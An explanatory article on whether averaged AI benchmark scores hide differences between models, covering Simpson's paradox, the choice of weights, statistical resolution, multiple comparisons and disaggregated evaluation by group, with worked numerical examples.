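# Do Aggregate Evaluation Scores Hide Differences Between AI Models?

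## What an average score keeps and what it removes

An aggregate score combines many test results into a single number, usually by averaging them. Developers announce these scores when they release an AI model, public leaderboards rank models by them, and buyers and regulators rely on them to compare models quickly. Two models with the same score can still differ in which questions they get right, which people they serve well, how reliably they repeat a success and how they behave after months of use. Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter, partly because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

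Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Through text, they can also produce computer code and take actions. Developers build them in two stages. During pretraining, the long first stage, the program processes an enormous body of general text and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. During post-training, developers shape the result into an assistant, using example conversations, ratings of its answers and practice on tasks. Developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international expert review.

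Evaluators compare finished models by running them on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses GSM8K as its worked example, in which a model earns credit when its short answer exactly matches the reference answer. According to *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), the evaluator usually gives each item a score, often 1 or 0, and then reduces all the scores to a few figures such as percentage correct. A slice falls between a single item and the total, and is a subset of items or users that share a property, such as the algebra questions or the users who write in Korean.

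### One equation, many unknowns

Suppose a benchmark divides into slices, numbered by g. Write s_g for a model's score on slice g and w_g for the weight of that slice, with the weights adding up to 1. The aggregate score is

S = Σ w_g × s_g

When the score is plain percentage correct, the weight of a slice is simply its share of the items. If models A and B take the same test, the difference between them is

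S_B − S_A = Σ w_g × (s_g,B − s_g,A)

so a loss on one slice can cancel a gain on another. A model that scores 90% on one half of a test and 50% on the other has an aggregate of 70%. So does a model that scores 70% on both halves. With ten slices there are ten unknowns and one equation, and any set of changes whose weighted sum is zero leaves S where it was.

The average keeps the expected score on an item drawn at random from that mix. This is enough for someone whose questions come in the same proportions and who cares only about the total number of right answers. But someone who asks only the second kind of question will get 50% right answers from one model and 70% from the other.

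An average score also limits how badly a model can do on any part of the test. If a model errs on 5% of all items, its error rate on a slice that makes up a tenth of the test can be at most 50%, because more errors would push the total above 5%. But it can fail every item in a slice that makes up a twentieth of the test or less. A high average therefore rules out large failures on large slices but not on small ones. Burnell and colleagues describe a system for classifying faces by sex that was 90% accurate overall but wrong 34.5% of the time on women with darker skin.

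### Net change and gross change

The same cancellation happens between two versions of one model. An update raises the score from 70 to 72 items out of 100. Perhaps the new version solves two more items and has lost none. Perhaps it solves ten that the old one failed and fails eight that the old one solved. The net change is 2 in both cases, while the gross change, the number of items that moved at all, is 2 in one case and 18 in the other. (Some of the 18 may be luck, since a model often answers the same question differently on a second attempt.)

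Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, expresses this with two quantities. Let F⁺ be the total improvement on the items that got better, divided by the number of all items, and F⁻ the total decline on the items that got worse, divided by the same number. The net change is F⁺ − F⁻, and the gross change, which Reynolds calls item instability, is F⁺ + F⁻. For the update above, the net change is 0.02 and the gross change is 0.18. Reporting both shows how much the improvements and declines cancel out.

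Gross change also misses persistent failures, as Reynolds shows with three constructed cases of 100 items each. In the first, no item moves. In the second, 50 items improve by 0.20 and 50 worsen by 0.20. In the third, no item moves, but ten have the same serious expected loss before and after the change. The net change is zero in all three cases. Item instability identifies the second case, but no measure of change can distinguish the harmless stable model in the first from the model in the third, which keeps failing the same ten items.

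### When the total reverses every part

Averages can do something stranger than cancel. Consider two models that have each answered 100 items, though not the same ones.

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 51 of 100 |
| Model B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78 of 100 |

Model A is better on both easy and hard items, yet it trails by 27 points overall. This is Simpson's paradox, named after a statistician who described it in a 1951 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the share of recorded patients who died was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

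Model B's total is 27 points higher because the two totals weight easy and hard items differently. Model A's total is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 40 = 51, and model B's is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78. Each is a correct average, but of a different mix of items. If both models had the same half-and-half mix, A would lead by 7.5 points, 67.5 to 60. The difference in mix therefore shifts the gap by 34.5 points in B's favour, because B faced more easy items than A.

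The encyclopedia derives two conditions that a reversal requires. First, the models must face different proportions of easy and hard items. If the proportions are the same, a model that wins on every slice also wins overall, because each slice adds to its lead. Second, the slice scores must overlap, so that the weaker model's score on an easy slice exceeds the stronger model's score on a hard one. The encyclopedia also cites simulations in which no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables showed a full reversal. This is only partly reassuring, because real data are not random tables, and people who choose which model to use may create the difference in mix themselves. If users send their hardest problems to the model they trust most, its average success rate will fall.

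So Simpson's paradox cannot occur when two models have both taken the whole of the same benchmark, with fixed weights. It can occur in comparisons pieced together from incomplete results. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) finds that rankings by simple averages get steadily less accurate as the fraction of missing results and the gap in difficulty between items grow together. One of its cases is an evaluation of cybersecurity products with only 67% of the results filled in. Comparisons across languages carry the same risk. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which labels the items of 54 benchmarks by subject and skill, finds that the widely used knowledge test MMLU leans towards the humanities and social sciences in English, while 76.1% of the questions in its Korean counterpart are about science and engineering. A model that scores lower in Korean may be worse at Korean, or its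 score may be lower because the Korean test has more science and engineering questions.

### Who chooses the weights

Giving both models the same test removes the paradox, but if neither model wins on every slice, the weights still decide which one comes first. The two models from earlier, one scoring 90% and 50% on the two slices and the other 70% on both, tie when the slices have equal weight. The uneven model leads if the first slice gets slightly more than half the weight, and the even model leads if it gets slightly less.

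Equal weighting is also a choice, and evaluators seldom defend it. Burnell and colleagues point out that in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, a simple average gives understanding sports the same weight as causal reasoning. How a test is divided also affects its weight. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which builds a combined scale from the average scores of many benchmarks, acknowledges that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence on the scale, even if every answer stayed the same.

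The effect of the choice of weights on a ranking varies between evaluations. *StoreBench* (2026), a test in which models run an online shop, combines scores for business results, reliability and continuity. Moving weight from business results to reliability made Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swap fifth and sixth place, but left the top four of the seven models in the same order. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found a much less stable ranking on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which publicly ranks 4,576 models on six benchmarks. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights, and the leader changed in 38% of them. When they kept the weights close to equal, it still changed in 12%. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on the competition mathematics benchmark. The leaderboard is probably less stable because many of its thousands of models score very close to first place, while the seven in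 *StoreBench* are further apart.

Sha and Zhao also prove a limit on how much an average of two benchmarks can preserve. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of ρ across models, no combination with positive weights can correlate with both benchmarks more strongly than √((1 + ρ)/2). Two of the leaderboard's benchmarks have a correlation of 0.96, so the limit is 0.99 and averaging them loses almost nothing. Two others have a correlation of −0.64 within a selected group of 188 models, which lowers the limit to 0.42. Across all 4,576 models, the same pair has a correlation of about 0.5, mostly because the full list has a different mix of small and large models. What an average removes therefore depends on the models being compared as well as on the benchmarks.

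### Other things that evaluators average over

A score can average over repeated attempts as well as over items and people. A model that succeeds 70% of the time may solve seven items in ten on every attempt and the rest never, or it may solve each item on seven attempts out of ten. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute NIST, describes a set of language models that averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question and more between questions than on the logic task. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns evaluators that how they combine attempts changes what the test measures. It suggests average accuracy for typical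 performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk.

Developers average during training too. They track a model's progress by its loss, the error that training reduces, and the usual loss curve averages this error over many pieces of text. A smooth curve could therefore combine many abrupt improvements that happened at different times. Once a model is in a live service, a monthly average combines results from the first minutes of a task with results from its tenth hour, and good days with bad ones.

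### What it would take for an average to conceal something

Every average discards information, and nobody would abandon averages for that reason alone. The claim that aggregate scores hide differences between AI models is stronger, and it depends on four steps.

1. Averaging maps many different profiles to one number.
2. Real models differ beneath the average by more than noise would produce.
3. Some of these differences matter to a decision.
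4. Finer measurement can find them at an acceptable cost.

Arithmetic settles step 1. The other steps are empirical, and the charge fails wherever one of them does.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* gives a first indication for step 2. Among 15 open models, pairs with similar total scores differed by a median of 1.24 percentage points overall and by an average of 4.70 points within subjects. The within-subject figure is somewhat inflated because absolute differences cannot cancel out and chance variation increases them. The share of such a gap that is due to chance depends on the number of items in each slice.

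Step 3 is to check whether anyone would act differently. The same work tested models for an imagined legal chatbot and found that the top model on a test set matched to the job was different from the top model on a general one, although the same two models took the first two places on both. Burnell and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which an AI system for breast cancer screening outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had caught. A hospital that saw only the overall scores might replace its radiologists, while seeing the individual errors would give it reason to keep them alongside the system.

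Much of the raw material for step 4 already exists. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that every benchmark run produces a result for each item, but evaluators routinely discard these results after computing the total. Its archive holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Analyzing such data is harder than storing it. Someone must label the items before anyone can group them, small groups need more items to give a stable result, and an analyst who tries enough groups will find a difference in one of them by chance.

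### Leaked answers and wrong tests

People often raise two other faults of benchmarks alongside this one, but they are separate problems. Contamination occurs when test items get into a model's training data, so that the model can score well from memory. To guard against it, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that keeps the test data from developers, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported. The other fault is a lack of construct validity, when a test does not measure the ability it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence on this point.

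A test can have leaked questions or measure the wrong skill without its average hiding anything. A model that has memorised every answer scores 100% on every part of the test, so its average describes its results accurately. If a test of legal trivia is presented as a test of legal reasoning, the results on each question are as misleading as the total. A well-designed test with no leaked questions can still give two very different models the same score of 70%. Item-level results help investigators spot leaked or badly made questions, which a total almost never reveals, but those questions then need to be replaced because a finer breakdown of the old scores won't fix them.

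## How small a difference a test can detect

A benchmark score depends partly on luck. If the benchmark's makers had picked other questions of the same kind, or if the model had answered the same questions a second time, the score would have been slightly different. The resolution of a test is the smallest difference between models that it can reliably detect. Slices of a test have poorer resolution than the whole because they contain fewer questions, so comparing two models on slices can turn up gaps that are only noise.

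### The error on one score

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a randomly drawn item correctly. Each item then contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar items. At a score of 70%, it is about 1.4 points with 1,000 items and 6.5 points with 50. About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so a model that scores 70% on a slice of 50 items has a 95% interval of about ±13 points, from 57% to 83%. Halving the interval takes four times as many items.

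*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out this textbook treatment for language models when most question-and-answer benchmarks still came without error bars. The treatment assumes that the items are a random sample from a larger population of possible questions. Someone who cares only about these exact questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public, can ignore the error from sampling questions and consider only how much the model's answers vary between runs.

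On tests with fewer than a few hundred items, the formula usually gives error bars that are far too small, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. For example, if a model answers all 50 items correctly, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the standard error, although 50 correct answers don't prove that the model never fails. Bowyer et al. recommend other methods, some of them Bayesian, for small tests.

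### Two models on the same items

If two models with scores near 70% took separate tests of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times that of one score, or about 2 points. Usually both models take the same test, and evaluators can do better by subtracting item by item. The difference on an item is +1 if only model B gets it right, −1 if only model A does, and 0 otherwise. Let q be the share of items that only one model gets right, and d the difference in scores. The squared item difference is 1 on a share q of the items and 0 on the rest, so its average is q and the variance is q − d². The paired standard error is

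SE = √((q − d²)/n)

On a 1,000-item test with q = 0.2, a 2-point lead for model B means that B alone solves 110 items and model A alone solves 90. The standard error is 1.4 points, so the lead is 1.4 standard errors, below the 1.96 required at the usual 5% threshold. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 16% of the time (the p-value). If the models disagreed on only 5% of the items, the same 2-point lead would be 2.8 standard errors and quite convincing.

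The other 800 items, which both models solve or both fail, don't affect the test's result. Deleting them would increase both the lead and the standard error about fivefold, from 2 points to 10 and from 1.4 to 7. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, therefore treats the number of disagreements as the effective size of a paired test.

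Disagreement on a fifth of the items is fairly typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For two models that score near 70%, this means that q, the share of items on which they disagree, is about 0.21. Closely related systems can disagree much less.

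### The smallest reliable difference

If the true difference is exactly at the threshold of 1.96 standard errors, a test has a 50% chance of detecting it. Evaluators usually want an 80% chance, which requires a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The minimum detectable difference is then roughly 2.80 × √(q/n).

| Items | 95% interval on a score of 70% | Minimum detectable difference, q = 0.2 |
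|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.7 points | 17.7 points |
| 200 | ±6.4 points | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | 1.3 points |

For very small tests, it is safer to count the tasks that one version passes and the other fails. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), which tests ways of making AI agents more reliable, uses 60 tasks per benchmark. If a change makes no real difference, each of these disagreements is equally likely to favor either version. The p-value is 6.25% if there are five disagreements and all favor the same version, and about 3.1% if there are six, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six. An improvement must therefore raise the score by at least 10 points to be significant, even if it causes no losses.

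Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, the number needed to detect a 3-point difference in his worked example. In that example, he assumes that the evaluator has removed all the randomness in the models' answers. If the evaluator samples only one answer per question, and the answers are as random as in another of his examples, the same formula gives nearly 3,900 questions.

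Many published rankings fall short of these standards. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked 40 comparisons between five models on four benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The tests were too small to detect a gap of the size displayed in 11 of them, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less. Every gap above 5 points passed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten failed. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, has 39 models in its ranking, and only 15.8% of neighbouring pairs have intervals that do not overlap. Ten models share the top tier. (Non-overlap is a stricter demand than a paired test, so some of those neighbours may be distinguishable after all.)

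A finding of "no significant difference" is not evidence that two models are equal, because the test may be too small to detect the difference. A test with 200 items will often miss a true difference of 5 points.

### Questions that come in groups

All these formulas treat items as independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one problem into several languages. A model that misreads the passage may miss every question about it. A clustered standard error accounts for this by adding the correlations within each group to the variance. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula, so the benchmark was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, clustering nearly doubled the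 error.

Differences between subjects, which an average hides, can also make a gap between models harder to detect. In Kotawala's MMLU-Pro comparison, the models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects. Once Kotawala allowed for this, the requirement rose to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark has, and the number of neighbouring pairs in the ranking that the test could not separate rose from four to six of nine. This correction is right for comparing the models across subjects in general, but someone whose work covers the same 14 subjects in the same proportions can rely on the smaller figure.

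### Noise from answers, prompts and raters

A model's answers vary between attempts because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Wang separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Adding questions reduces both, while repeating the same questions reduces only prediction noise. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, the gap between two typical models must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

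Miller advises against removing prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Lowering it changes the model under test and can make the items differ more from one another. Suppose a model's pass probabilities on a true/false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0. The answers are no longer random, but the variance that remains is three times what repeated answers could have reached.

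The format and wording of the prompt add another source of noise. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) ran 15 small open models on a school science benchmark in 32 configurations, which combined four wordings of the instructions, four orders of the answer options, and either zero or two solved examples. They estimated the reliability of question difficulty, meaning the share of the differences between questions that reflects their average difficulty for the model across configurations. With a single configuration, reliability was at most 0.65 for every model, so at least a third of the apparent variation in question difficulty was due to the prompt. Averages over all 32 configurations were much more reliable, at 0.91 or higher in most of the cases they examined on three other benchmarks.

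Averaging over prompts can also hide reversals in which model scores higher. In Li and Ni's study, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points without solved examples and led by 16.6 points with two. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, and in 15 of them the pooled average showed a single winner. But all but one of the 16 involved Llama-3.2-3B. Its accuracy on the science benchmark recovered from 0.67 to 0.89 when the examples appeared as earlier turns of a chat, so most of the reversals may come from that model's poor performance with one prompt format.

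Evaluators make many such choices at once. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six Norwegian models under two reasonable setups, which differed in how they posed the questions, scored the answers and combined the tasks. The two rankings disagreed on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs of models, and more items would not have reconciled them. The standard error covers only the sources of uncertainty that the evaluator varied or modelled.

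When people grade the answers, their disagreements also affect what a test can detect. Benchmarks commonly collect three to five ratings per item and keep the majority view. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology showed that capturing the range of opinion generally takes more than ten raters per item. A total of about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the evaluator divides them well. A test of agreement with the majority needs many items with few raters each, while a test of the whole spread of opinion needs fewer items with more raters each. Raters also have habits, such as strictness, that carry over from item to item. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, the best number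 of raters per item on a toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20.

### Items at the floor and the ceiling

Items that both models always solve (at the ceiling) or always fail (at the floor) can't distinguish the two, and they shrink the gap between the models' average scores. If two models solve the same 900 easy items out of 1,000, a 20-point lead on the other 100 becomes a 2-point lead overall. As models improve, more items reach the ceiling, so the same benchmark questions become less able to distinguish between models.

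In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI studied how this affects developers, who commonly train small models on several candidate datasets and then train a large model on the dataset that produced the best small one. They measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs of datasets that the small models put in the same order as the large ones. They defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as the variation in one model's score over the last few checkpoints (saved copies) of its training, with both divided by the average score. Neither signal nor noise predicted decision accuracy well alone, but their ratio accounted for about 63% of its variation between benchmarks.

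The small models scored near the minimum on hard tasks. Under the usual right-or-wrong scoring, decision accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was 51%, about as good as tossing a coin. Heineman and colleagues then scored each model by the probability it assigned to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Two models that both fail a problem can still assign different probabilities to its solution. Decision accuracy rose to 90% on the mathematics problems and from 68% to 95% on a set of basic programming problems. This score measures something slightly different, because a model can assign a reasonable probability to the correct answer and still never produce it.

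More questions do not always help. Heineman and colleagues found that using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios led to better decisions than using all of them. Faulty questions may be part of the reason, since half of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

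Safety tests often look for behaviour that a model almost never shows, so models pass nearly every item. If a model's true failure rate is r, its chance of passing all of n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A clean run of 1,000 trials is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million requests. Ruling out a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 requests takes about 300,000 clean trials. Two models with failure rates of one in a thousand and one in a million will usually both get perfect scores on a test of 100 prompts.

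In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get around this limit by estimating the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, instead of recording only a pass or a fail. They do this either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of a particular harmful answer directly. The probability is tiny for most queries and much larger for a few. After a double-logarithmic transformation, the ten largest probabilities tend to lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed them. Extending this line forecasts the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

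They tested the method on several Claude models with up to 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all combinations of test size and target size, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

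Developers can use these results as a warning that a model with no failures in testing may still fail over more queries, but the results are too rough to certify a low failure rate. The largest extrapolation covered a factor of 1,000, while popular services handle billions of queries a day. The method also assumes that real users ask the same kinds of questions as the test, but people trying to misuse a model will change their approach when it fails.

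### The price of looking in many places

Dividing 1,000 items into 20 equal slices leaves 50 in each and makes the standard error about 4.5 times larger. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 items per language. It calculates that if two systems disagree on a quarter of those items, their scores must differ by 34 points for the test to detect a difference. Their scores can differ by at most 25 points, because the gap cannot exceed the share of items on which they disagree. *PolyRoute* is therefore right not to rank systems by language.

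Comparing more models raises the chance of a false alarm, where a test finds a difference between two equal models. At the 5% level, each comparison of equal models has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Across twenty independent comparisons, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance is somewhat lower when the comparisons are related. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equal models and found at least one false alarm among the six pairs 19% of the time, compared with the 26% expected if the comparisons were independent.

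The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. In Mandujano Reyes's test of six real models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did afterwards. The correction also makes small differences harder to detect. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), which corrects for 78 comparisons, needs a true difference of 4.26 standard errors for an 80% chance of detection, compared with 2.80 without it. Detecting a gap of the same size therefore takes 2.3 times as many items.

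False-discovery control is more lenient than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences, instead of the chance of any false alarm. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values of m comparisons from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. It then reports every comparison up to the last one that passes. With 20 slices, the threshold is 0.0025 for the smallest p-value, the same as under Bonferroni, but 0.025 for the tenth. This suits an analyst listing suspicious slices to check on fresh items. Bonferroni is the better choice when a single false claim would be a serious problem.

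Both methods need a valid p-value for each comparison, which is hard to get if the analyst has first searched through many possible slices. A permutation null avoids this problem. The analyst shuffles the model labels within each item, which removes any real difference between the models but keeps the difficulty of the items the same. If items come in groups, the labels must move together for the whole group. The analyst then repeats the entire search on many shuffled copies of the data and records the largest difference each time. A real finding should be larger than nearly all of these. Li and Ni tested their own method on shuffled data and found a false difference in 5% to 7% of the shuffled benchmarks, close to the intended 5%.

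Chance alone can produce large gaps between equally good models on small parts of a test. If two such models disagree on a fifth of the items and the test is divided into 20 slices of 50, the largest gap in any slice will typically be about 14 points, and about one time in twenty it will reach 20. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that the scores of 15 open models differed by an average of 4.70 points within subjects. If those models disagreed on a fifth of the items, chance alone would produce an average gap of that size in subjects with about 58 items each, but only 1.6 points in subjects with 500.

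## Differences between groups of people and kinds of question

Searching through many slices produces false alarms, so evaluators often choose a few groups before they see any results. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting results separately for such groups instead of as one overall figure. The groups can be people, such as women and men, or kinds of question, such as algebra and geometry. Other fields have long done this. The US Food and Drug Administration requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age, according to *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021).

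### Faces and X-rays

The best-known example in AI is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a test of three commercial programs that classify a photographed face as female or male. Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly people with lighter skin, who made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4% and 7.4%. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from the parliamentary websites of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, whose parliaments had roughly equal numbers of women and men. They sorted the faces by sex and by skin type, which they rated on a scale from dermatology.

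The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of the women with darker skin, but none misclassified more than 0.8% of the men with lighter skin. The older collections could hardly have revealed this gap, because an error rate of 34.7% on 4.4% of the images adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. The same error rate on a quarter of the images adds 8.7 points.

Barocas and colleagues report that the three companies later addressed the disparities. One then stopped developing face-based systems, and another refused to sell face recognition to US police departments. In 2019 NIST published error rates for commercial face recognition by race, sex, age and country of birth. Other researchers found that five commercial speech recognisers made far more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, and that six object classifiers did worse on photographs from poorer households.

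In medicine, the group that matters may have no label. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worse on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal, than on patients who had already been treated. The overall score mostly reflected treated patients, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

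A radiologist noticed the difference between these two groups while reading through the model's mistakes, and only then labelled the test images to measure it. For a model that detects hip fractures, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues labelled the types of fracture beforehand. That model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. These made up 13% of the fractures but about seven of the twelve that the model missed.

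Evaluators in medical imaging still mostly slice by whatever attributes the hospital recorded, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), and this misses failures caused by unrecorded details of how an image was taken. Developers have also turned worst-group performance into a training goal. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes GroupDRO as the standard method of this kind. It trains a model to do well on its worst group instead of on average, but the developer must already know, at least roughly, which cases belong to which group. (Other methods search for the groups automatically.)

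### Who draws the groups

Either the developer or an outsider can run a disaggregated evaluation. Outsiders are more credible, as Barocas and colleagues point out, but they can often see only a system's outputs. Developers know their systems better and can test them before release, but they seldom publish what they find. Both can also choose groups that suit the conclusion they want. Suppose a face classifier has these accuracies, with equal numbers of people in the four groups:

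| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Lighter skin | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| All | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A developer could truthfully report no accuracy gap by sex or by skin type even if the classifier fails 40% of the people in two of the four groups that combine sex and skin type. Real cases are less extreme, but in *Gender Shades* the error rate for women with darker skin was higher than the rate for all women or for all people with darker skin. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results for both the single factors and their intersections.

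Dividing people by several factors at once quickly makes the groups small. Five yes-or-no factors produce 32 groups, so a test with 1,000 people has only about 31 in each, far too few to detect any but very large differences. Choosing a few important groups in advance, along with the hypothesis, is more practical and makes it harder to pick a convenient grouping afterwards. By this standard, Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory, meaning that they suggest differences but don't conclusively establish them.

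A gap between groups can also have a cause other than group membership. NIST found that face recognition failed more often to match two photographs of the same person when that person was Asian than when they were Black or white. Its report notes that this may be because the time between the two photographs differed between groups. An evaluator can remove such a factor by holding it constant, but this may hide a real problem. Poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test with only well-lit photographs will understate the gap. *Gender Shades* may have understated gaps in this way, because it used parliamentary portraits with fairly uniform lighting and poses.

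Group labels are often sensitive and sometimes wrong. An evaluator who infers race or gender from a photograph may assign a label the person rejects. Asking people directly is more accurate, but it is expensive and puts the burden of taking part on groups that are already disadvantaged. Some people may not want the dataset to exist.

Errors in the answer key can make a model look weaker on one kind of case than it is. In one dataset that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used, X-rays of bones and joints are labeled normal or abnormal, but only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease had the correct label. A model trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for that disease. Poor labels probably account for part of this gap.

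### The mean, the worst group or the gap

Evaluators must also decide how to summarise the group results. Suppose a service has three groups of users, which make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the total, and a choice of three models:

| | Largest group | Middle group | Smallest group | Mean | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 88% | 60% | 88.0% | 60% | 32 points |
| Model B | 85% | 84% | 80% | 84.3% | 80% | 5 points |
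| Model C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70.0% | 70% | 0 points |

A different model comes first on each of the three measures. Model C has the smallest gap between groups, but it is worse than model B for every user. Equal performance is therefore a poor aim by itself, because a developer can achieve it by making the system worse for the groups it serves best.

The choice between A and B is harder. For every 1,000 users, B makes 20 fewer errors than A in the smallest group but 57 more in the other two combined. A is better if all errors are equally harmful, but B is better if an error in the smallest group does more than 2.85 times as much harm as one in the other groups. Missing an untreated collapsed lung could easily do that much more harm. Missing degenerative joint disease probably would not, since Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider it rarely significant or unexpected as a finding.

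The service could also give model B to the smallest group and model A to everyone else. It would then make 100 errors per 1,000 users, compared with 120 for A alone and 157 for B alone. But it would have to know which group each user belongs to, which again raises the problem of sensitive labels.

Worst-group scores depend on how many groups there are. If a model's true accuracy is 70% on each of 20 slices of 50 questions, its lowest slice score will typically be about 58% by chance alone. A worst-group score from a test with 20 slices is therefore not comparable with one from a test with three.

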